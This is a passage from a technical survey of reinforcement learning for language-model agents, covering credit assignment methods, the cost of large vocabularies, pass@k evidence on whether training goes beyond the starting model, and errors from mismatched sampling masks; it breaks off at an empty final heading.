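The counterexample applies only if the agent's choice depends on something missing from the log, such as a screenshot that the text leaves out. During training, the software has the model's exact input and draws each token at random. Comparing two attempts that took different actions after identical inputs is therefore fair, as in a randomised trial, even if the environment has hidden state. Long inputs almost never repeat exactly, so methods that compare attempts have to match them on less than the full input.

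### Comparing actions from a recurring state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) matches steps by their current observation alone. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) describes how the software runs several attempts at the same task, collects every step at which the environment returned the same observation, and compares what followed each action. In an example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, choosing the first item on a results page scored higher than choosing the second, and both scored higher than moving to the next page.

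The reward that follows step $t$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$, is $g_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k$. With $\gamma$ below 1, an action that leads to success sooner scores higher. GiGPO adds a step comparison to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt:

$$A_t=A^{\text{attempt}}+\omega\,\frac{g_t-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the matched steps, and $\omega$ is a fixed weight. Suppose five of eight attempts produce the same directory listing after turn 2. Three then upgrade the library and fail, while the other two do something else and succeed. Without discounting, the step comparison gives −0.82 to each upgrade and +1.22 to each alternative, which identifies the upgrade as the mistake without an extra model or extra sampling.

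Matching on observations works best where agents keep returning to the same rooms or web pages. In a coding task, few observations match after the first turns, because each attempt edits different files and gets different output. Matching can also group different situations together. At turn 10, two attempts may show identical directory listings although only one has the upgraded library, and GiGPO would compare their next actions as if they had started from the same state.

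The reward also depends on what happens after the action. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the step comparison when most of the variation in rewards at a state seems to come from later events rather than the action taken there.

*My FAULT* (2026) tested whether training methods penalise the right step of a failed attempt. A separate language model judged 300 failed attempts, marking the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. GiGPO's largest penalty rarely fell on that step, because it penalises a failed attempt at every state that a successful attempt also reached. The paper's own method, which relies on the agent's diagnosis of its failures, agreed best with the judge. However, the judge may be wrong about which correction would have led to success.

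*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant called GACA. It measures how improbable the agent's response at each turn was under its own policy, relative to its other responses in the attempt, and gives the step comparison more weight at turns with more improbable responses. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks.

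| Weight on the step comparison | Success on ALFWorld |
|---|---|
| None (attempt advantage only) | 85.9% |
| All (step comparison only) | 84.6% |
| Best of five fixed weights | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns of each attempt | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Shuffling is a useful control because it keeps the same weights and changes only which turns they apply to. But the shuffled weights did worse than a fixed weight close to GACA's average, which scored 92.4%. GACA's 4.5-point lead over the fixed weight is therefore a fairer estimate of its benefit than its 8.3-point lead over the shuffled weights. That estimate is still uncertain, because GACA's result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run. The extra calculation takes only 0.09 seconds in an iteration of about 372 seconds.

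### Critics that score whole turns

A turn-level critic predicts after each turn how the attempt will end, so it can score a situation that no other attempt has reached. Zhang describes two early versions. ArCHer (2024) trains the critic on stored attempts and uses its scores as rewards for the tokens within each turn. SWEET-RL (2025) also gives the critic information that the agent lacks, such as the correct answer.

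In *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) replace the critic's numerical score with text. Their critic predicts short summaries of what may happen next and uses them to explain what is wrong with an action. The same model, given a different prompt, then writes a better action, and the policy is trained to imitate it. Such an explanation could include advice to check the project's required version before upgrading, which a score of −0.4 can't convey.

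Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, first tested an ordinary PPO critic on ALFWorld and WebShop. Like the VinePPO researchers, they checked whether the critic ranked possible next actions in the same order as the measured results. For turns far from the end, its ranking was close to chance, so it would be little help with a mistake at turn 3 of 30.

The SCALE method gives the critic a second output that predicts the probability that the task will eventually succeed. It applies GAE to the changes in that prediction from turn to turn and adds the result to the usual advantage, giving it less weight when the predictions for the current batch are inaccurate. The table shows average scores for Qwen3-8B on BFCL-v4, which tests the use of software functions, and AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps.

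| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 36.3 | 26.7 |
| SCALE without the success prediction | 43.3 | 39.9 |
| SCALE with the prediction, but no credit from it | 46.3 | 44.0 |
| SCALE with credit from the next change only ($\lambda=0$) | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| SCALE | 51.8 | 49.1 |

The success credit adds only 5.5 points on BFCL-v4 and 5.2 on AppWorld, so most of the lead over PPO comes from other changes. Some of it may come from computing advantages for whole turns. SCALE did worse when it used only the next change in predicted success than when it used no success credit, whereas the privileged critic for maths did best at that setting. A single change in the prediction seems useful only when the critic is very accurate. SCALE takes about as long per iteration as GRPO.

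### Credit found in hindsight

Hindsight methods start from the finished attempt and ask whether an action is more common among successes than it is overall. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s_t,a_t)}{P(\text{success}\mid s_t)}.$$

In the coding example, the policy upgrades the library 30% of the time, but only 6% of its successful attempts include the upgrade. The ratio of 6% to 30% is 0.2, which matches the fall in the chance of success from 50% to 10%.

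The difficulty is estimating how often successful attempts contain the action. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the classical method trains a separate model for this, while HCAPO runs the policy again with the outcome added to its input. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which introduced HCAPO, acknowledges that small models may reason too poorly to give precise credit, and that adding the outcome makes the input unlike the policy's usual input. Self-distillation has a similar weakness. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome doesn't distinguish an action that contributed to success from one that came before a lucky success.

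Scores so far give little reason to prefer hindsight to matching. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists HCAPO at 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 90.8% and 72.8% for GiGPO. Those gaps are smaller than the variation between runs.

### Credit traced from the verifier's checks

VICT assigns credit using the program that scores the task. The program's pass or fail result often combines several checks. For a flight booking, it may check that the booking exists, the price is within budget and the route is correct. A programmer writes an adapter that exposes these checks and the facts they depend on. VICT then identifies which checks decided the result, finds the logged actions that changed or revealed the relevant facts, and adjusts only the advantages of those actions. An agent that finds the right product but buys the wrong size can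 get credit for the search and a penalty for the purchase. If VICT finds no reliable link, it leaves the ordinary group advantage unchanged.

In the coding example, a hidden test fails because a function doesn't exist. The trace leads to turn 18, where the agent wrote the call, but not to the library upgrade at turn 3, which doesn't appear in the patch. Penalizing turn 18 is still useful, because avoiding that function would also have prevented the failure, but it doesn't teach the agent not to upgrade the library. Li and colleagues state that a link makes an action eligible for credit but doesn't prove that the action caused the result.

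They compared VICT with simpler ways of using the same checks, training the 7-billion-parameter model three times for each.

| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| Random links between checks and actions | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit only for final actions, such as a purchase | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Credit for the action nearest in time | 88.0% | 77.1% |
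| A separate reward for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
| VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

The random links are the most informative control, because nearly all of the benefit disappeared when the same checks and evidence were used to credit the wrong actions. However, rewarding each check separately achieved about two thirds of VICT's gain over GRPO. The GRPO figures also match those published earlier in GiGPO's comparison, so the differences among the other rows are more trustworthy than the gain over GRPO.

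The adapters took 118 to 238 lines of code and 6.5 to 11.5 hours of work, and tracing added 12% to 17% to training time. That effort and added time are reasonable for a developer whose tests already run separately. The method doesn't suit tasks where a judge gives one overall score, or where hidden state decides the result.

### When every attempt fails

Comparing attempts gives no credit when all of them fail, which is common early in agent training. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) sampled attempts from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on several long tasks. The model failed in 96.5% of attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts showed something useful, such as a valid command or measurable progress.

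TRCA therefore scores each step against a rubric that a language model writes for each type of task before training. The rubric rewards new evidence and completed subgoals and penalises invalid commands. The agent receives part of the reward only the first time it meets a condition, so it gains less by repeating an easy step. In the coding example, the upgrade is a valid command, so a rubric that doesn't mention library versions would not penalise it.

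*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) uses a fixed model to give each step a probability, then compares that probability with the average over all steps of all attempts at the task. Scoring a 50-step attempt takes a few seconds. The title is too optimistic, because the paper warns that the credit does harm when the actions that complete a task are ones an untrained agent performs badly. For example, if an agent's early purchases are usually wrong, those steps score below average, and training may teach the agent to stop buying anything.

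### Evidence that the credit is in the right place

A higher benchmark score can't show that a method credits the right turns, since much of the gain may come from something else, as it did with SCALE. The strongest evidence would be a match between the method's credit and the effects researchers have measured by restoring the environment. Researchers could take tasks that allow exact snapshots, plant a decisive choice at a known turn in some of them, and run both the original action and an alternative many times from the snapshot. A correct method should give the planted turn credit with the right sign and rank it above harmless turns, even when it comes long before the end of the task.

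The ranking test by Liu and colleagues comes close to this standard, but they show its results only for the ordinary PPO critic. For SCALE's critic, they plot explained variance and loss, but VinePPO's experiments on maths showed that a critic can explain most of the variation in rewards and still rank steps badly.

Agreement with human annotators or a language-model judge is weaker evidence. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) points out that annotators may consistently call a step defective even when it has no identifiable effect on the outcome.

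Training experiments can add indirect evidence if they move the credit to the wrong turns and keep everything else the same, as VICT does with random links. They also need equal budgets and several training runs. Zhang checked 42 of the papers in detail and found that 39 tested the effect of their credit method separately. Only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget across the methods they compared, and only 10 repeated the training, so chance differences between runs could account for many of the smaller reported gains.

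## What a large vocabulary costs

At each step, the policy draws one token from a vocabulary of, say, 50,000, and even perfect credit assignment covers only the tokens it drew. Evidence suggests that the size of the vocabulary matters much less than how often the policy draws the tokens that lead to success. Before this evidence, many researchers suspected that having so many choices would make reinforcement learning a poor fit for text, because its early successes were in video games with a handful of buttons.

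### Choices per step and possible responses

The term "large action space" can refer to two very different numbers. One is the number of choices at a single step, here 50,000. The other is the number of possible responses, which for a length of 1,000 tokens is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000}\approx 10^{4{,}699}.$$

The policy chooses one token at a time, so the software never has to list every possible response. To draw one response from the full set, it computes 50,000 probabilities at each of 1,000 steps, or 50 million in all. Finding a correct response can still be hard, because if the policy gives all correct responses a combined probability of one in a billion, it has to generate about a billion responses to produce a correct one.

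In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) calculate how many scored responses are needed to train a simplified language model with $k$ tokens in its vocabulary and responses of length $N$. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and training changes only the last layer of the network. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability of $\alpha$, the number needed grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. A starting model that does no better than random guessing has $\alpha=k^{-N}$, so the number can grow like $k^N$. A reward after every token, showing whether the response is correct so far, reduces the worst case to roughly $k\times N$. In the example above, that is 50 million instead of $10^{4{,}699}$, ignoring other factors.

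Most real tasks have many acceptable responses, so they are rarely as extreme as the exponential case. The factor $1/\alpha$ matches the coverage coefficient of $1/p$ for pass/fail training. The vocabulary affects this factor only through the starting model's probabilities.

### Why the gradient stays small

It would be natural to expect noisier updates from a larger vocabulary, but the effect is slight. The network gives each token $j$ a score $z_j$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

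$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}.$$

If the policy draws token $a$, the derivative of $\log\pi_a$ is $1-\pi_a$ for that token's own logit and $-\pi_j$ for every other logit. The squared length of this gradient is

$$(1-\pi_a)^2+\sum_{j\ne a}\pi_j^2=1-2\pi_a+\sum_j\pi_j^2.$$

Averaging over the tokens that the policy might draw gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\lVert\nabla_z\log\pi_a\rVert^2\big]=1-\sum_j\pi_j^2.$$

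This average never exceeds 1, however large the vocabulary. It is 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and 0.99998 for 50,000. Real policies are far from uniform, which lowers the average. It is at most 0.64 when the most likely token has a probability of 0.6, and at most 0.02 when that probability is 0.99.

The gradient for the network's weights also depends on how the weights affect the logits, so this calculation doesn't limit the size of the whole update. But it does show that adding tokens to the vocabulary adds little noise by itself, whereas in the earlier example every extra choice in the response added more. (PPO's ratio clipping is a separate matter, because it handles rare tokens badly.)

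### Useful tokens that the policy rarely draws

Suppose that only one token at some position leads to success. If the policy gives that token probability $p$, the average gradient on its logit is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.0001 at $p=0.0001$, or about 2,500 times smaller.

This weak push is uneven across batches. At $p=0.0001$, the useful token appears in only about 1% of sets of 100 samples from that position, and the other 99% contain no success to learn from. It takes about 6,900 samples to have a 50% chance of seeing the token at least once, and about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. In a real run, the samples also diverge after a few tokens, so the policy seldom returns to the same position.

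Penalising failures doesn't help the useful token much either. When the policy draws a wrong token and gets a negative advantage, the update raises the logit of every other token in proportion to that other token's probability. A competitor with a probability of 0.3 gets 3,000 times the increase of the useful token at 0.0001, even if the competitor is as wrong as the token drawn. Methods such as NLPO, which rule out unlikely tokens, can't solve this because they may exclude the useful token.

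### Evidence from machine translation

Translation researchers studied this problem before today's language models existed. They trained a system on pairs of sentences, then used reinforcement learning to raise its BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely its output matches a human translation.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues argued in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that reinforcement learning mostly promotes tokens that are already likely. They simulated a single choice among 30,715 tokens, with starting probabilities from a real translation system. The best token earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly moved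 even after a million updates. In the real system, when the top-ranked token was wrong, the correct one ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

In full translation training, a meaningful reward raised BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73, while a constant reward of 1 for every translation raised it from 30.31 to 30.72. The researchers suspected that most of the gain came from making already likely tokens more likely, regardless of the reward.

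Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, disputed this. They pointed out that the earlier experiment had used reinforcement learning on the same data the system was originally trained on, which left it little to learn. They also found only small gains within one collection of texts, but when they moved a system to a different collection, BLEU rose from 20.4 to 22.6 with the plain policy gradient, to 24.5 with an average-reward baseline, and to 27.1 with a method that compares five translations of each sentence. A constant reward produced no gain. Sampling at a higher temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance, moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks. So the reward did matter, and part of the earlier failure came from the experiment's setup.

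Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of vocabulary size most directly, in *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained systems with a target vocabulary of either 1,000 tokens or the usual 17,000 to 31,000. The table gives BLEU scores before and after reinforcement learning.

| Translation into English from | Usual vocabulary | 1,000 tokens |
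|---|---|---|
| German | 25.07 → 25.67 | 21.83 → 23.23 |
| Czech | 15.16 → 15.33 | 13.79 → 14.62 |
| Russian | 16.67 → 16.90 | 14.63 → 15.73 |
| Turkish | 12.76 → 12.98 | 10.37 → 11.96 |
| Average gain | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The average gain was four times as large with the small vocabulary, and more of the correct tokens moved up from low ranks. But the small-vocabulary systems started 2.3 points lower on average and were still 1.3 points lower at the end. Weaker systems have more room to improve, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference in gains. A small vocabulary also splits words into more pieces, which makes each response longer.

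Yehudai and colleagues also ran a simulation that separates the total number of actions from the number of different ones. They took a task with 10 actions and made 400 copies of each, so the policy had 4,000 options. In one version, the network's last layer started with identical weights for all copies of an action. These weights encoded which actions were the same, but not which ones earned a reward. This network learned faster than one with random starting weights, and faster still when the researchers froze the last layer. When they froze a random last layer, the network did not learn at all.

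Identical output weights help because rewarding one copy of a token then changes the earlier layers exactly as rewarding any other copy would. Real tokens are rarely exact copies, but many have similar uses, and a good output layer gives them similar weights.

The researchers tried this on translation by using the output layer of BERT, an older Google language model trained on far more text, and freezing it. Final scores were 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but about 1.1 points of that gap existed before reinforcement learning began. Reinforcement learning added about 0.6 points with BERT's layer and 0.2 without it.

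### The argument that few tokens are real options

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the old worry about large vocabularies hardly applies to a pre-trained language model, because such a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. In a Llama model with a vocabulary of about 32,000, they found that after the first token of a response, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16 had more than 90%. They conclude that the effective action space is small and that training can do without much of PPO's noise reduction. They tested this by varying $\lambda$ in preference training. The reward was highest at $\lambda=1$, the setting with the most noise and the least bias, and fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$.

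The argument is convincing about noise and agrees with the gradient calculation, but it doesn't remove the problem of coverage. Sixteen choices at each of 1,000 steps still allow about $10^{1{,}204}$ responses. The concentration of probability that keeps gradients small also keeps the policy from trying unusual tokens. Tokens outside the top 16 may make up nearly a tenth of all draws, but any particular one can be extremely rare.

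This matters less in preference training, where a better answer is often a small variation on what the model already writes. But a hard maths problem may require a step to which the model assigns a very low probability. In that case, the effective action space is large enough only if training can find responses that the starting model almost never gives.

### Whether training goes beyond the starting model

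Researchers often study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several maths benchmarks. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds.

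For example, suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. The average score for a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the starting model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

Pass@k becomes less trustworthy as $k$ grows, because it also counts correct answers that come from faulty reasoning. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a response only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and reports that training helps at every value of $k$ by this measure. This weakens the claim that trained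 models can solve fewer problems than their starting models, but it doesn't show that they solve problems the starting models can't.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, on physics and maths. The study divides each change in score into three parts:

- Finishing is the change from answering before the token limit.
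- Reliability is the change from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is the gain on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong, minus the same figure with the two models swapped.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets.

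Yang also checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only 5 of them. Most of the rest were due to luck or differences in how the answer was written. In one set of 121 cases, the starting models solved 87 when given 56 more attempts.

This is strong evidence about small open models, but all 20 started from models that already wrote long reasoning, so the easier discoveries may have come before this training. Reach also leaves out problems that the starting model never solved but sometimes failed to finish. If those counted as unsolved, only ProRL v2 would have a reach above 2 points, at 6.7. It trained for 3,000 steps and accounts for two of the five genuine physics wins, although longer training didn't predict more reach across the recipes.

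Other experiments suggest that training can find something new. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. Its pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. The researchers call this a discovery phase followed by a sharpening phase. The early rise shows that the model became able to solve more problems within 1,024 attempts, but some of those problems may have needed only slightly more than 1,024 attempts before training.

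*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with its method, MaxRL, solved three problems that neither the starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base, nor a GRPO-trained version solved even with many samples. Both of the other models also assigned very low probability to the MaxRL model's solutions. Three problems is a small sample, though, and a solution can be improbable because of its wording rather than its idea.

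*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found long periods with hardly any success followed by a sudden jump. This happened in two model families, on puzzle programs and on code that simulates bouncing balls. Such a jump needs at least occasional successes, partial credit or help from easier tasks.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) uses a simplified setting that mixes short and long problems to prove how easier tasks can help. The policy learns the short problems first. Its success rate on longer ones stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly once it is noticeably above zero.

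The earlier example of 20 two-way steps shows why. A policy that guesses at every step solves such a problem about once in a million attempts, but it solves a 5-step version 3% of the time. If practice on the short problems raises its success to 90% per step, it solves the 20-step problems 12% of the time. Correct long solutions, which the starting model almost never wrote, are then common enough for training to reinforce, even though training never depended on guessing all 20 steps correctly.

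### How rare is too rare

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured the limit in a small world of text puzzles. In one puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures it is better to try the hammer. The researchers wrote all 9 million games their models first learned from, so they could control how often the models switched tools at that point.

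When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the games, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to make it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training reduced its already low probability by a quarter to a half. The vocabulary had only 108 tokens, so coverage can be poor even with a small vocabulary.

They found that one number predicted which runs would learn. It is the expected number of groups containing at least one attempt that makes the switch and wins:

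$$\sum_{\text{groups}}\Big[1-(1-q)^{N}\Big],$$

where $q$ is the starting model's chance of such a success in one attempt and $N$ is the group size. An expected 10 successful groups gave a run a 10% chance of learning the switch, 35 gave an even chance, and 80 gave 90%. When the researchers increased the budget four or eight times for the 1-in-232 case, 15 of 20 runs learned it, almost exactly as predicted.

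The threshold of 35 is specific to these puzzles and this training recipe, and the models had at most 85 million parameters. The count still helps to show why "rare" depends on how many responses are sampled. R1-Zero's training run had about 333,000 groups of 16 responses. If a useful kind of response had a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing on every prompt, about 53 of those groups would contain it, even if training never made it more common. At 1 in 10 million, the expected number of groups would be about 0.5.

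Successes on one problem can also help on another. In one run, the policy never tried the new tool on one of the nine kinds of obstacle, yet its probability of switching to it on that kind rose by 93 percentage points. The policy had apparently learned a general habit of changing tools after failures. A model can therefore learn to produce a response it never sampled in training, if it succeeds often enough with the same skill on other problems.

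The count also suggests how to use a limited budget. One success in a group is enough to point the update in the right direction, so further successes in the same group add little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. Showing the same 400 problems eight times instead of once raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. With a single long run, 9 of 10 seeds learned the switch, but only 3 did when the budget was split into eight fresh starts, because each restart discarded the progress made so far.

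If more sampling takes too much compute, a developer can edit the responses instead. *MInTRL* (2026) inserts a few corrections into the policy's responses. If every corrected token has a probability of at least $\nu$, then $N$ corrections can produce responses up to $(1/\nu)^N$ times less likely than those the policy normally writes. With $\nu=0.01$, three corrections give a factor of a million. According to the paper, however, a policy may not learn reliably from responses that are too far from its own.

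## Restricting, grouping or selecting tokens

Developers can forbid some tokens, treat several tokens as one action, or train only on tokens where the policy was uncertain. The evidence for most of these changes is modest, and restricting the tokens available during sampling can cause serious errors unless the training software applies the same restriction.

### Masking unlikely tokens

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, suspected that large vocabularies were a core cause of unstable training. Their method, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. NLPO keeps a second copy of the policy and refreshes it only after a fixed number of updates. At each step, it uses this copy to find the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, usually 0.9. The mask restricts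 the policy to tokens in that set.

GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. NLPO scored 0.611 for sentiment and PPO scored 0.602. When both started from a model that had already learned from example reviews, PPO scored 0.626 and NLPO 0.620. NLPO scored lower with stricter masks, at 0.588 with a threshold of 0.5 and 0.579 with a threshold of 0.1. It generally outperformed PPO across seven text tasks, but the models had at most 220 million parameters.

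The researchers think the mask helps because it keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself. If so, NLPO works mainly by limiting updates, and its results provide little evidence about whether the vocabulary was too large. They also warn that a starting model with little knowledge of the task will mask the wrong tokens.

A grammar can supply the mask instead. If the output has to be valid JSON, a common data format, the sampling software tracks which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of every other token to zero. After an opening brace, for example, it allows only a quotation mark, a closing brace or white space. This prevents attempts from failing because of a misplaced bracket. But a grammar constrains only form, so a well-formed command can still delete the wrong file. The policy also isn't trained to follow the format unaided, so it may need the same grammar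 after training.

### When the gradient ignores the mask

The usual ways to restrict a sampler are top-k, which keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability reaches $p$. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The policy gradient is derived for tokens sampled from the full policy, so it's wrong if the training software doesn't account for this truncation.

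Suppose a policy $\pi$ has five tokens and the sampler $\mu$ keeps the top three. Suppose also that every token gets the same advantage $c$, so the reward doesn't favor any of them. Drawing token $a$ changes the logits in proportion to $c(e_a-\pi)$, where $e_a$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others. The average of this quantity is $c(\pi-\pi)=0$ over draws from the full policy, as it should be, but $c(\mu-\pi)$ over draws from the truncated sampler.

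| Token | Full policy $\pi$ | Sampler $\mu$ | Average push at $c=+1$ | Average push at $c=-1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.30 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.20 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| D | 0.12 | 0 | −0.12 | +0.12 |
| E | 0.08 | 0 | −0.08 | +0.08 |

After one step of size 1, the combined probability of D and E falls from 20% to 17.3% if $c$ is positive and rises to 23.0% if $c$ is negative, although the sampler never drew either token.

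Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, prove that the direction is general. They measure a policy's spread by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_j \pi_j\log\pi_j,$$

which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For any sampler that favours likely tokens, including top-k and top-p, a small update with a constant positive advantage lowers the entropy on average and a negative one raises it.

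GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the responses in a group, but not necessarily over the tokens. If a correct response has 1,000 tokens with an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one has 3,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.5, the average per token is −0.25. Long responses fail more often, so the average tends to be negative. Training then shifts probability towards tokens that the sampler excludes.

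The training software can remove the error by applying the sampler's mask before it computes probabilities. In the example it would also use 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the average push would be zero. This requires the sampler to record which tokens it kept at every position. *Stale but Stable* (2026) takes the simpler route of sampling from the full vocabulary at temperature 1, with top-k and top-p off. (Temperature divides the logits before sampling, so the training software has to apply any other value as well.)

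Importance ratios, the standard correction for samples from a different policy, don't remove the error. They multiply each sampled token's gradient by the token's probability under the full policy divided by its probability under the sampler. In the example, this ratio is 0.8 for A, B and C, so 80% of the error remains. Reweighting the sampled tokens can't correct for tokens the sampler never draws.

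Wang, Steeves and Liu tested this on a model with 2 billion parameters, using top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. They compared two ways of handling responses that reached the length limit. Counting them as failures raised the entropy, and leaving them out of the loss lowered it. That difference almost disappeared when they sampled from the full vocabulary or applied the sampling mask in training, but 98% of it remained when they used importance ratios.

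The effect on accuracy can be large. A partly trained model with 9 billion parameters fell from 78.7% accuracy to 75.3% after ten more updates with the mismatch. With the mask in training it rose to 84.2%, and with full-vocabulary sampling to 84.0%. Some of those gains may be recovery, because the starting model had already trained with the mismatch for 20 updates. In a longer run of the smaller model, accuracy fell to zero by update 50 with the mismatch but reached 69.2% by update 100 with the corrected software.

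The researchers also surveyed public training recipes and technical reports. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampler, 7 trained with an uncorrected mismatch. NLPO's published algorithm has one too, since it samples from the masked policy but computes its ratios without the mask. Grammar masks cause the same kind of error, but its direction is unpredictable because a grammar can exclude the most likely token.

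### Treating several tokens as one action

A macro action is a run of tokens that the training software treats as a single decision. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds macro actions to PPO without changing the vocabulary. The policy still generates one token at a time. Afterwards, the software splits the response into groups, typically of five tokens, and multiplies the token probabilities within each group to get the group's probability. Each group gets a single advantage.

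Grouping tokens shortens the horizon but enlarges the set of possible actions. With groups of five and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a response of 1,000 tokens contains 200 decisions, each a choice among $50{,}000^5\approx3\times10^{23}$ sequences. The number of possible responses stays the same, so a rare solution is as hard to find as before.

Chai and colleagues argue that fewer decisions make the gradient less noisy. Plain REINFORCE has the same gradient whether the action is a token or a whole response, so the benefit must come from how PPO uses its critic and limits its updates. For example, GAE at $\lambda=0.95$ gives the final reward almost no weight for a token 1,000 steps before the end. With groups of five, that token is 200 steps from the end, and the weight rises to about $0.00004$. Raising $\lambda$ might have much of the same effect.

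On summarisation, a model with 2 billion parameters needed 1,700 updates to match the reward that ordinary PPO reached in 3,700. Human judges preferred its summaries 74% of the time but its dialogue answers only 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance with 50 examples per comparison. On programming problems, a larger model's success rate rose from 7.0% to 9.5%.

Groups of fixed or random length earned higher rewards than groups based on grammar, so the gains don't seem to depend on finding meaningful phrases. The best length varied by task and measure. For summaries, treating the whole response as one action earned the highest reward, but GPT-4 preferred the summaries from groups of five. For dialogue, groups of ten earned the highest reward. Grouping also makes PPO's limit on probability changes stricter for each token, since a group of five tokens becomes 28% more likely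 when each token becomes 5% more likely.

### Splitting an agent's action into tokens

Some methods for agents choose among complete actions, such as "walk to the kitchen". TWOSOME, for example, scores every action on a short list of allowed actions and rescales the scores into probabilities. This suits a simulated kitchen with about ten possible actions, but not a coding agent, because nobody can list every program it might write.

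*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) treats each token of the action as a decision, so the software doesn't need a list of possible actions.

Developers may discount later rewards by a factor of 0.95 for each action. If the software applies the same factor to every token, the reward for a 5-token action has a weight of 0.81 at its first token, but the reward for a 128-token action has a weight of only 0.0015. Training can then favor short wording even when the longer action is better. The POAD method applies the discount only between actions and uses a factor of 1 within them. This provably keeps the token-level objective consistent with the original one.

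In two household simulations, POAD learned faster than TWOSOME and finished at least as well. It also beat a version that discounted every token, and the gap was larger in data-science coding, where actions had up to 128 tokens. Lowering that version's discount factor within actions from 0.95 to 0.5 made it progressively worse, as the theory predicts. The experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, and the household results averaged only three runs. The inconsistency doesn't arise for developers who don't discount at all.

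### Learning a smaller set of actions

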